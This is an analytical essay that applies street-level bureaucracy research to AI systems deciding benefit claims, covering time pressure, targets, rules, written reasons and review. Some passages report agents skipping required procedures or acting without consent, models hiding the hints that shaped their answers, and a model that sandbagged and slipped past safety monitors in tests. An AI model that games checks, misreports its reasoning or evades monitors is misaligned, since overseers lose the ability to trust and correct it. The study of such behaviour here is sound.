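A language model doesn't have to be indifferent in this sense. It can read a claimant's own account and change its answer because of one sentence, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did when the riddles changed. Some models even prefer questions from people in distress, which makes them more like Zacka's caregiver. But an operator can remove this advantage by telling the model to read only the form or to reply with only a number. A sympathetic tone also doesn't prove that the model paid attention to the case, since it may write a kind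 letter about the wrong facts.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In the housing experiments, different models favoured different households, and the two small models could not reproduce their own rankings. But this variety differs from the kind Zacka values. Two caseworkers who disagree about a family can explain their reasons and perhaps change each other's minds, whereas chance differences between two runs give the office no reasons to compare.

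Models can also share a weakness. All nine models in the riddle experiment, which came from several companies, did worse when the trick was missing. An agency that bought systems from three suppliers might still find that all three missed the same unusual claims.

Schmitz and Bryson object to the phrase "identically-disposed systems" because it treats software as separate individuals who replace staff one for one. They think the real danger is worse, because an agency that uses AI to save money may keep fewer employees and give them less independence, leaving it less able to resist extreme policies. They also suggest that calling AI systems "indifferent" may be too optimistic, since the systems could be biased towards the interests of the companies that provide them.

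Another objection, from McCann of the University of British Columbia's law school, is that an algorithm has no discretion of its own. He argues that the threat is that it restricts the discretion legislators and the public expect officials to exercise. This is a useful correction for systems that only recommend, because their effect depends on how freely officials can depart from the recommendation. In St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the simple rules in about a quarter of cases. An office that made them follow a model's ranking would prevent those departures and lose the records that could show whether the departures had helped.

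## Does more time per case help, and would it help AI systems?

If officials skip demanding work because they are short of time, they should do some of it when they have more time. The promotion study could not test this, because a promotion only takes hours away from a patent examiner. Other research on patents, employment offices and schools looked at officials who gained time.

### What more examination time would cost and save

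In February 2010, the US Patent Office gave all its examiners two more hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman used this change and the exact dates of promotions in their 2020 study of drug patents. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first and adds secondary patents later, for example on the dose or a gel form of the drug. Makers of cheaper generic versions have to either wait for these patents to expire or challenge them in court, so a weak secondary patent can keep prices high.

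Frakes and Wasserman expected time to matter more for secondary patents. An examiner can search for a chemical structure quickly, and the rules on whether a similar compound counts as new are fairly clear. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious takes a wider search and more judgment.

The researchers judged a patent's validity by whether the European Patent Office had allowed the same invention. It had done so for 84 percent of the secondary patents and 92 percent of the active-ingredient patents. After examiners received the two extra hours, the rate for secondary patents rose by 9.1 percentage points, while the rate for active-ingredient patents barely changed.

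This meets the fourth test of coping, because the shortfall shrank when the pressure eased. But every examiner received the extra time, so there was no comparison group, and something else that changed around 2010 could explain the rise. The estimate also looks too large. Two more hours increased the time for a drug application by only about a tenth, yet the effect is almost as big as the one Frakes and Wasserman attribute to 50 percent more time. They treat the 2010 change only as a check on their main result.

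In the main result, secondary patents from examiners at grade GS-14 were about 10 percentage points less likely to have European approval than those from examiners at GS-11, who get roughly 50 percent more time. From this, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50 percent more time would reduce the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points. Their estimate treats a European refusal as proof that the American patent is invalid, but a refusal is only a sign that it might be.

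They calculate that the extra time would take about 225,000 hours a year for 23,418 applications and cost about $20 million. They expect it to save about $44 million in litigation by reducing court disputes over these patents by 58 percent. That percentage comes from lawsuits after a 2011 change in the law. When they counted lawsuits over the whole period, the difference between grades was smaller and could have been due to chance. If their other figures are right, though, a reduction of about 26 percent would cover the cost.

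Cheaper drugs would add to the benefit. Frakes and Wasserman removed a tenth of the secondary patents at random from the official list and found that the last patent on each drug would expire 82 days earlier on average. For the 164 drug products approved each year, that adds up to about 37 years of earlier competition. They halved this to 18.5 years, an assumed reduction to allow for patents that courts would have struck down anyway. Buyers would save about $1.4 billion, most of which the manufacturers would lose. On the same figures, society as a whole would gain only about $33 million, from people buying more of the cheaper drugs, but this still exceeds the cost.

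The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that examiners should not get more time for every application. He thought detailed scrutiny was better left to the courts because so few patents are ever litigated or licensed. The drug figures partly support his argument, since only about 411 secondary patents a year protect an approved drug. The office can't tell in advance which ones will, so it would have to spend more time on all 23,418 applications. Frakes and Wasserman can reply that a bad drug patent does a lot of harm before a court rules on it, and that 37 percent of challenges to secondary patents end in a settlement, which often keeps the generic version off the market. Their reply is much weaker for ordinary patents, which are litigated far less often.

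The benefit may also fade. The quality of secondary patents fell sharply after a promotion but returned to its earlier level within about a year. Frakes and Wasserman think growing experience made up for the lost hours. If examiners can adapt to having less time, they may also get used to having more, so the lasting gain could be smaller than 10 points.

### Lighter caseloads in employment offices

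Germany's federal employment agency made a much bigger change in 2007, when it added 490 caseworkers to 14 of its 779 local offices. Each caseworker there had about 40 clients on unemployment insurance, compared with about 100 elsewhere. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?*, compared how results changed in these offices and in similar ones that received no extra staff.

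Over the first year, the additional staff reduced the local unemployment rate by 0.39 percentage points, from 3 percent. The share of clients who found regular work rose by 1.9 points, from about 32 percent. People were unemployed for an average of about six fewer days, although this estimate was less reliable than the others.

The agency did not choose the offices at random, but it chose them mainly to get a good regional spread, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. A more serious problem is that the 14 offices also had to sign new performance agreements and assign more of their staff to finding vacancies, so the results reflect all of these changes together. The results also come from a year when the German economy was booming.

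The new caseworkers may have paid for themselves. Spending fell by about €1.2 million per office even with their salaries included, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true saving could be zero. In an earlier version of the study, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) calculated that lower benefit payments covered the hiring costs after about ten months.

The offices registered about 6 percent more vacancies, but the rate at which they penalised clients, for example for missing an appointment or not looking hard enough for work, rose by 63 percent. An agency that is supposed to both support and police people may do more of both when it has more time.

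A randomised trial in Austria found the same mixture. Böheim, Eppel and Mahringer (2022) report that lower caseloads led to more meetings, job offers, places on programmes and sanctions. Clients spent less time unemployed, both because they found work sooner and because more of them left the labour force. According to *The Impact of Lower Caseloads in Public Employment Services on the Unemployed*, which covers the same trial, women and foreigners spent more time out of the labour force as a result. The trial found lower caseloads cost-effective, but an office that measures success by how quickly people leave its register would also count people who had given up looking for work.

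### Does relief reduce discrimination?

Lipsky thought that a heavy workload encourages officials to rely on stereotypes. Andersen and Guul (2019), in *Reducing Minority Discrimination at the Front Line*, tested this with Danish teachers. Randomly chosen teachers received paid time to prepare and teach two additional reading and writing lessons. The curriculum stayed the same, so they had more time to cover it.

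Near the end of the experiment, the teachers read about an imaginary boy who had fallen behind at school and had trouble concentrating. For half of them he was called Mathias, a common Danish name, and for the other half Yousef, a name common among immigrants from the Middle East. The teachers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it would be wise to accept him into their class. The table shows the average ratings implied by Andersen and Guul's estimates.

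| | Mathias | Yousef | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional lessons | 3.48 | 2.63 | 0.85 |
| Additional lessons | 3.21 | 3.07 | 0.14 |

The gap between the ratings for Mathias and Yousef almost disappeared among teachers with additional lessons. More than a third of the narrowing came from a lower rating for Mathias, although that drop could be due to chance. The lessons seem to have made teachers more willing to accept Yousef, but there is no sign that they became more willing to accept pupils in general.

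Missing answers make the result less certain. Only 161 of the 196 teachers rated the boy. Among teachers without additional lessons, 90 percent of those asked about Mathias answered, but only 67 percent of those asked about Yousef did. If the teachers who skipped the question would have rated Yousef unusually high or low, the true gap in that group differs from the measured one.

Andersen and Guul's other experiments suggest that workload matters. In a survey of 890 teachers, a minority name lowered the rating by 0.24 points when the boy would join the teacher's own class. The name made no difference when teachers were asked whether pupils like the boy described should in general move into ordinary schooling, which would not directly add to their own work. But the two questions described different boys with different difficulties. In another survey, teachers were more willing to accept a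 boy called Ahmed if a second teacher came with him for eight hours a week. That survey had no version with a Danish name, so it can't show whether the help reduced discrimination.

The American teachers in Jilke and Tummers's experiment favoured minority students. Andersen and Guul suggest this may be because the teachers compared students side by side, which is a poor way to detect unintentional bias. Each Danish teacher in Andersen and Guul's experiment with additional lessons saw only one boy. The experiment is small, but it tests whether a change in working conditions changes the bias, which most research on stereotyping in public offices does not.

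### Protecting the new capacity

Lipsky would expect new demand to absorb gains like these. The German pilot is a weak test of his warning because it lasted only a year and covered few offices. People also had to register at their nearest office, so better counselling could not attract clients from other towns. Andersen and Guul apply Lipsky's warning to their own remedy, and add that teachers may stop noticing a lighter workload once they are used to it.

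The patent office has little protection against new demand. An applicant can respond to a rejection by filing again, and in 2007 repeat filings made up more than 40 percent of the backlog. In 2016 the office charged large companies $1,600 for an examination that cost it about $4,200. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) therefore proposes giving examiners, especially experienced ones, more time, while setting fees that cover the cost of examination and limiting repeat applications.

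Those protections suit companies better than people who need help. A fee would keep the poorest claimants out of a welfare office, and a limit on repeat claims would stop people from reapplying after a hasty decision. An agency could instead tie its funding to the number of people it serves. Guul, in *Political Solutions to Discriminatory Behavior*, argues that providers discriminate when serving a minority citizen seems to cost more than the funding they receive per user, or when they can't meet demand. If he is right, the funding also has to reflect how much work each person needs.

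An agency with a fixed budget could guarantee a minimum time for each case and let the queue grow. This protects the quality of decisions but makes people wait longer, which is another form of rationing. A longer queue can also undermine the guarantee, since Frakes and Wasserman find that the patent office tends to grant more patents when backlogs and financial pressure grow.

An operator that buys more reasoning for an AI system faces a similar risk. If it sets only a total budget, the reasoning available for each claim will gradually shrink as new claims arrive. A minimum budget per claim would prevent this. Unlike a welfare office, the operator can usually add capacity within minutes if it is willing to pay.

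### Where extra effort helps an AI system

In the Qwen3 experiments, more reasoning helped most on questions of medium difficulty, but even there accuracy fell once the reasoning passed a certain length. Anthropic also reports smaller gains at the higher effort levels of some Claude models.

These results are for mathematics, programming and average tasks. A benefits office would need to know how many more of its own difficult claims a system decides correctly for each additional dollar spent. It could find out by running claims with known correct decisions at every effort level and recording accuracy and cost separately for easy and hard claims.

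The invented office with 80 easy claims and 20 hard ones shows why the average can mislead. Careful work takes 5 units of effort per claim instead of 1. It raises accuracy on hard claims from 60 to 90 percent but does not improve accuracy on easy ones. The table shows the expected results for different ways the system could spend its effort.

| Claims that get careful work | Units of effort | Correct decisions out of 100 |
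|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88 |
| 20 chosen at random | 180 | 89.2 |
| 20, of which half are hard | 180 | 91 |
| The 20 hard claims | 180 | 94 |
| All 100 | 500 | 94 |

Each additional correct decision takes about 13 units of effort if the system recognises the hard claims, and about 67 if it works carefully on every claim. A system that identifies only half of the hard claims uses as much effort as one that identifies them all, but gets half the benefit.

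The mistake could be systematic. Language models often gave the famous answer to an altered riddle because it looked like the original. A system that treats familiar-looking cases as easy would put the least effort into claims where one unusual sentence changes the answer. Any extra effort might then go to long, untidy claims whose outcome was never in doubt. The office could detect this by putting a random sample of the supposedly easy claims through the careful procedure and counting how many decisions change.

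Effort should also depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose careful work raises accuracy by only 5 points on a claim that could decide whether a family loses its home, and the office considers an error there ten times as bad as an ordinary one. Careful work on that claim then prevents the equivalent of 0.5 ordinary errors on average, compared with 0.3 for one of the hard claims. The family's claim should get careful work first, although it is easier. A system that assigns effort by difficulty alone would put the hard claim first, and the claim form may not mention the possible eviction.

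More effort can also serve the wrong purpose. If the instructions stress fraud, a model given more time to reason may use it to find more reasons to refuse people, much as the German offices found more reasons to penalise their clients. The office therefore needs to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments.

### Scarcity or habit?

A larger budget should remove a shortcut caused by lack of budget, but it should do much less for a system that learned in training to stop early. A quick check is whether the system uses the extra budget. If it stops after 2,000 tokens when the limit is 2,500, and still stops there when the limit is 20,000, the limit was probably not the reason. This doesn't show that training was the reason, because the system may have finished the job or may be unable to do better.

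A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the same model on the same cases. One copy would lose points for every token it used, and the other would be scored only on accuracy. The developer would then give both copies the same hard claims, once with a low token limit and once with a high one. The table gives invented percentages of claims decided correctly under each explanation.

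| Explanation | Length penalty, tight budget | Length penalty, generous budget | No penalty, tight budget | No penalty, generous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Trained habit | 60 | 62 | 60 | 90 |
| Inability | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Real results would probably fall in between. If the copy with the penalty rose from 60 to 75 percent and the other rose from 60 to 90, more budget would have fixed about half of the problem. The developer should also make the copy with the penalty open every file and continue reasoning. If it then reached 90 percent, it would have learned not to use an ability it still had. If it stayed at 62 percent, the penalty might have damaged the ability.

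Some habits appear only when resources seem short. Cognition's coding agent stopped rushing when it had a larger context window, even though the engineers did not let it use the extra space. A developer who changed only the real budget in an experiment could mistake such a habit for an effect of actual scarcity. The developer should therefore also vary what they tell the model about its remaining budget while keeping the actual amount the same.

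If an AI system takes shortcuts because its budget is too small, the operator can pay for a larger one, which helps at least until new cases use it up. If the shortcuts are a habit that persists even under a generous budget, the operator would have to require the skipped steps explicitly, choose another model or persuade the developer to retrain this one.

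## Do targets, fixed rules and written reasons help?

More time helps little if an official or an AI system keeps skipping the same steps. An agency can then constrain how they decide by setting targets, fixing rules or requiring written reasons. But each of these gives an overloaded official another demand to meet, and examining the case more carefully may not be the easiest way to meet it.

### What targets did to English hospitals

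Lipsky thought staff shift their effort towards whatever the agency evaluates. He credited the sociologist Peter Blau with perhaps the first clear example. When an employment agency began judging its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, the counsellors focused on people who were easier to place. Police officers could meet a quota of traffic tickets in a single day, or lower the recorded rate of serious crime by classing burglaries as larcenies. Housing inspectors could visit more buildings by spending less time in each.

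These examples show how staff can meet a target without improving the service, but they don't show whether targets ever improve it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) looks for both real improvement and targets met without it in England's National Health Service. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each of the service's organisations, called trusts, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal, so Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, which allows a rough comparison.

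| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than 4 hours in the department | Share over 4 hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April–June 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or brought in extra staff for the measured period |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst trusts rose from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times |
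| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody in England by March 2003, against 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Spot checks in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts |

Patient surveys, whose answers hospitals could not alter, suggest that part of the improvement was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent two years later. But by then the official figure was 96 percent, so either many patients misremembered, the records overstated performance, or hospitals did better during the measured period than in the rest of the year.

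From the ambulance figures, it seems that the penalties mattered more than the target. The 75 percent target had existed since 1996, yet performance jumped only when the target became a key part of the star ratings. Some of the jump was false, because trusts had recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 percent.

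Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the approach worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Both may be right, because waiting times can fall while something unmeasured gets worse. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

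A target is therefore safest when it measures nearly everything that matters. This is closer to true of waiting times than of the quality of a judgment. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care.

### Measures that a system cannot prepare for

Bevan and Hood argue that specifying a target completely in advance invites gaming. They would keep some details uncertain until afterwards, visit hospitals at random and audit the data. They illustrate the problem with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients. A statistical check on deaths in general practices, applied to historical records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think Shipman would probably have kept the number of deaths below the threshold if he had known about the check.

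AI developers can add measures too, for instance by rewarding a model for following the procedure as well as for reaching the right answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) did this with agents that use tools. Both accuracy and compliance improved, even on types of task left out of training. This suggests the agents learned more than how to pass one test, although the new tasks came from the same benchmark.

Keeping a measure secret from a model does very little if the measure still counts towards its reward. A hospital manager reads the target and plans around it, but training pushes a model towards whatever raised its score, even if nobody described the measure to it. It helps more to choose unpredictably which cases get a thorough check.

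In the invented office, for example, the grader missed half the errors on hard claims, so careful work scored only 0.15 points more for accuracy than hasty work. Each unit of effort deducted 0.05 points, and the extra effort of careful work deducted 0.20 in total, so training favoured haste.

Now suppose that a thorough grader rechecks one claim in twenty, chosen at random, and takes off 7 points for each error that the ordinary grader missed. Out of 100 hard claims, quick work leaves 20 missed errors and careful work leaves 5. The rechecks lower the score for quick work by an average of 0.07 points per claim, and for careful work by less than 0.02. The gain from care rises to slightly over 0.20 points per claim, just enough to make careful work worthwhile.

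The rechecks work only if the system can't tell which claims the thorough grader will see. If those claims always had unusually tidy files, for example, the system could learn to handle tidy files carefully and rush the others. Using different graders also helps, because one may catch an error that another misses, but this doesn't help with errors they all miss.

Developers can also keep a measure out of training and use it only to test the finished model. The measure stays informative until they start using its scores to choose between versions of the model, because that makes it a target too.

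### Can rules replace judgment?

Rules deal with favouritism more directly than targets do, because they limit which facts staff may consider. Once a computer decided on Dutch student grants, students could no longer be refused one because they had arrived by car. Boston's rule on where to offer housing was less successful, because staff still decided who counted as an emergency and used those decisions to do favours. Rules seem to work best against favouritism when they depend on facts that staff can't interpret generously for some people and strictly for others.

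A rule can also mean that an official doesn't have to look at the case, as the three-visit rule did for Boston's housing inspectors. A clerk who rejects late claims by the date stamp never has to read a hospital letter explaining the delay.

Researchers disagree about whether managers can remove frontline discretion and how much it matters. In 1981, Hasenfeld objected that Lipsky had no evidence that frontline discretion shaped welfare and schooling more than deliberate policies set at the top. For example, if an office gives each client ten minutes, its managers may have chosen that limit.

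In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, Tony Evans accepts that frontline staff still have discretion but argues that senior managers have a good deal too. Managers set priorities, interpret policy and allocate money, and so help create the shortages and contradictions that staff have to cope with. Evans thinks Lipsky wrongly treats managers as merely passing on official policy. Drawing on a study of two social work teams in one English department, he suggests that staff may use their discretion to bridge the gap between the policy and what managers have made possible.

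It isn't possible to tell from one department how common this is. But if Evans is right, a new rule moves discretion to the managers who write it, and may take away the freedom staff were using to make an impractical policy work. The people who write an AI system's instructions have the same power over it, and they usually also set its budget.

### Mandatory steps for AI agents

Telling an agent to read the file before deciding doesn't guarantee that it will. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. In 76 percent of the failed checks, the agent had left out a required step, or a step that had to come before or after another. A mandatory step is best at catching shortcuts like these, because an operator can check the log to see whether the agent opened the file.

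In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared two ways of giving agents a procedure. In July and August 2026, they had four models carry out business tasks such as vetting customers and classifying dangerous goods. In one version, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a program gave the model one step at a time and released the next only when the model reported finishing the current one.

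When the models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes produced the answer without following it. In the procedure for vetting business customers, 31 to 49 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, came without any of the prescribed checks. Showing the models one step at a time cut the share that bypassed the procedure to between 0 and 8 percent. A bank that vets customers without these checks can't show a regulator what it checked, even if the answers are right, and it has no protection when the model guesses wrong.

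Writing the rules more explicitly made this problem worse. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with words such as "MUST", named the tool for each step and spelled out the thresholds for each decision. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61 to 83 percent. But the share of its correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 percent, because it could infer some answers from the rewritten rules alone.

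Giving the models one step at a time helped the smallest one but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three larger ones, which could no longer look ahead or make up for mistakes in the procedure. Schabert and Peters had to leave out one procedure because its barcode check was faulty, and an agent following the steps exactly would have been wrong in 41 percent of cases. Strict checklists also make people less able to catch errors in the checklist.

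It is unclear how much of the new compliance was empty. Schabert and Peters counted a run as compliant if the model used at least half of the expected tools, and they did not check whether it used the results. When they required every tool, compliance under the step-by-step method was lower than before for two models, falling from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5.

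An operator can make it harder for an agent to say it has read a file when it hasn't by asking for details that only the file contains. An agent can write "I have read the medical evidence" without opening it, but it can't reliably give the dates of a hospital stay and the page they come from. It might still ignore those dates when it decides. To check, the operator could run the same claim twice, once with dates that excuse the delay and once with dates that don't. If the decision is the same both times, asking for the dates didn't make the agent use them.

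Mandatory steps also use up effort on cases that don't need them, such as the invented office's easy claims.

Agents sometimes break rules for reasons other than saving effort. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulations of real cases in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care. In 28 percent of the runs that achieved every required outcome, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed, such as the patient's consent.

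When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached the outcome and followed every rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for one model and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for the other. These models could follow a correct procedure but were bad at finding one, which suggests that haste was not the main problem. Better directions through each case would probably have helped them more than a stricter checklist.

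Some rule violations hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in runs with a perfect score for their results. In Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. An operator who only counted violations could spend a lot of effort on these and miss an agent that never asked for consent.

### What written reasons can expose

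A duty to give written reasons leaves officials free to use their judgment but lets other people examine it. Lipsky observed that clients rarely have the information to assess their treatment. They can't compare it with what others receive, and because they are isolated from one another, they tend to accept the official's view of their situation. If the official gives a specific reason, clients can dispute it.

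If a refusal letter tells a claimant that she missed an interview on 3 March, she can reply that the invitation arrived on 5 March. If the letter says only that she "failed to engage with the process", she doesn't know which fact to challenge, and the official may not have had one in mind. Stock wording like this satisfies the duty to give reasons with almost no effort, since one paragraph fits hundreds of cases. A supervisor can check for it by asking whether the letter would make equally good sense if sent to another claimant.

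A duty to give written reasons can also bias decisions if it covers only one outcome. If a welfare office required reasons only for refusals, its staff might approve claims more hastily, as examiners who were short of time did with applications at the US Patent Office.

AI systems make written reasons less useful as evidence that a case received attention. An official who writes a detailed letter has probably spent some time on the case, but a language model can write one in seconds without examining the file closely. The letter may mention the claimant's name, dates and circumstances and still not explain the decision.

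### Do models report what influenced them?

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning should mention the hint.

Anthropic researchers tried this with two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

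Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download or use through a shared service, and found large differences. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints in 39.7 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 percent. These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5 percent of their working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the notes also have more room to mention a hint because they often run to thousands of tokens. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the gap varied greatly between models, with notes and answers diverging in 19.6 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.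 A claimant who receives only the decision letter would see the final answer but not the more informative notes.

Stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). But a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. If so, its reasons may be least reliable when it has taken a shortcut. For example, a model that treats an unusual claim as routine could decide at once and then write several paragraphs that had no effect on the decision.

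Stated reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what its reasoning contained and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

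These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they may have little bearing on an ordinary benefit claim. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while observers learn less from its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

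### Reasons that an office can check

An office can check some written reasons against the file. If an AI system's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the discharge letter is dated 3 May, anyone can look at the letter. But the office has to trust a statement that the system gave no weight to the claimant's address. It can partly check a statement that the system considered all the evidence, because a log may show that the system never opened some files, though opening a file doesn't prove that it considered the contents.

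A stated reason can also be accurate even if the decision was not based on it. This matters a great deal to someone looking for bias, because a prejudiced decision-maker can usually find a true fact to cite, though it may not matter to a claimant who wants to know whether the facts support the refusal.

An office can test a reason for an AI system's decision, rather than take it on trust, by changing one fact and running the case again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method to study unexpected behaviour in several models. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The researchers suspected that the labels "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they renamed the labels "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

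An office could change a claimant's address in the same way and see whether the model's decisions change. It could not do this with an official, who would remember the first version. But the test only shows whether the address matters in that case, and it may miss other influences. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat their explanations as the full truth. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI system predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour.

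Developers can train models to explain themselves more accurately, but the training may improve only what they measure. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that raised performance by 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. Rerunning real cases with several changes to the prompt is a more demanding test. A complete investigation of this kind cost the researchers about $1 to $2, so an office could afford to investigate a random sample of its decisions, chosen by somebody other than the system's supplier.

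## Do review, appeal and professional norms help?

In both reviews and appeals, someone other than the decision-maker checks the decision. The office chooses which decisions to review, and claimants choose which to appeal. Professional norms are supposed to work earlier, by making officials unwilling to cut corners.

### Who appeals?

A claimant will appeal only if she suspects a mistake, knows she can challenge it and thinks it worth the trouble. Lipsky explains that many clients keep quiet because they may antagonise the officials they depend on if they demand their rights, or become known as troublemakers if they organise other clients. People who benefit from an error, such as an applicant who gets a weak patent from a hurried examiner, have no reason to appeal either.

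A low number of appeals can mean that an office makes few mistakes or that it discourages people from appealing. Suppose one office wrongly refuses 50 claimants a year but explains its refusals so clearly that 40 percent of them appeal. Another wrongly refuses 100 and sends them stock letters, and only 10 percent appeal. If all these appeals succeed, the first office loses 20 cases and the second loses 10, so the second looks better even though it made twice as many errors.

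The share of appeals that succeed can mislead in the opposite direction. In the United States, the Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over disability payments and other benefits, and veterans who lose there can appeal to a specialist court. Curda (2023) reports in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, that over three years this court sent back about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. Veterans who go to court probably have stronger grounds than those who don't, so the 80 percent figure can't be applied to all the Board's decisions. The court also often sent cases back because the Board had explained its findings badly, so the veteran might still lose the second time.

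Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) discuss a similar problem in American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires courts to design their processes so that decisions are accurate across large numbers of cases, as well as to provide opportunities for litigants who are able to use them. The same reasoning supports checking closed cases that nobody has complained about.

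### How many cases should an office check?

A random sample of closed cases includes people who did not complain, but a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases and the office checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, the office has to check roughly 3/*p* cases.

In the invented office, a fifth of the claims are hard. Suppose the system overlooks a decisive attachment in one of every 50 hard claims, or one of every 250 claims overall. The table shows how many claims the office must check to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error.

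| Claims sampled | Checker notices every example | Checker notices half of them |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 748 | 1,497 |
| Hard claims only | 149 | 299 |

If the office can tell which claims are hard, it saves four-fifths of the work by sampling only those. It should still check some of the others, since a hard claim may look easy when only one sentence in it is unusual.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals checks fewer than this. In 2023 it was reviewing about 164 draft decisions a month under its new appeals system and 137 under the old one. It chose samples large enough to estimate its overall accuracy each month to within five percentage points. But a fault that affects one case in 250 would appear in a sample of 164 in only about 48 percent of months. Reviewers would probably see several examples over a year, but someone would still have to notice what they had in common. Board officials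 told Curda that they had not fully analysed the trends or causes behind their most common errors.

### A review that made no difference

*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) and *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) are related studies that tested whether an earlier version of the Board's review improved its decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

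The review team saw a random selection of drafts, so the researchers could compare them fairly with the rest. They used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions as often as unreviewed ones, and the reviewed decisions did no better in court.

Ho and colleagues think the review was ineffective by design. The team was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and every error it recorded lowered that rate. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the Board reported accuracy of between 91 and 95 percent for over a decade. Yet when the team had found no errors in a draft and the veteran appealed, the court sent the decision back nearly three-quarters of the time. The Board later raised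 its output from about 50,000 decisions a year to 85,000 and still reported 94 percent accuracy. David Ames, who used to run the review office, said some of its most talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

The bar for recording an error was still high in 2023. Reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and they could send the judge a memo only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore the memo, and the Board did not monitor whether anyone had corrected the error. This kind of review is badly suited to catching shortcuts, because a judge who gave a difficult medical question too little thought may not have made an undebatable mistake.

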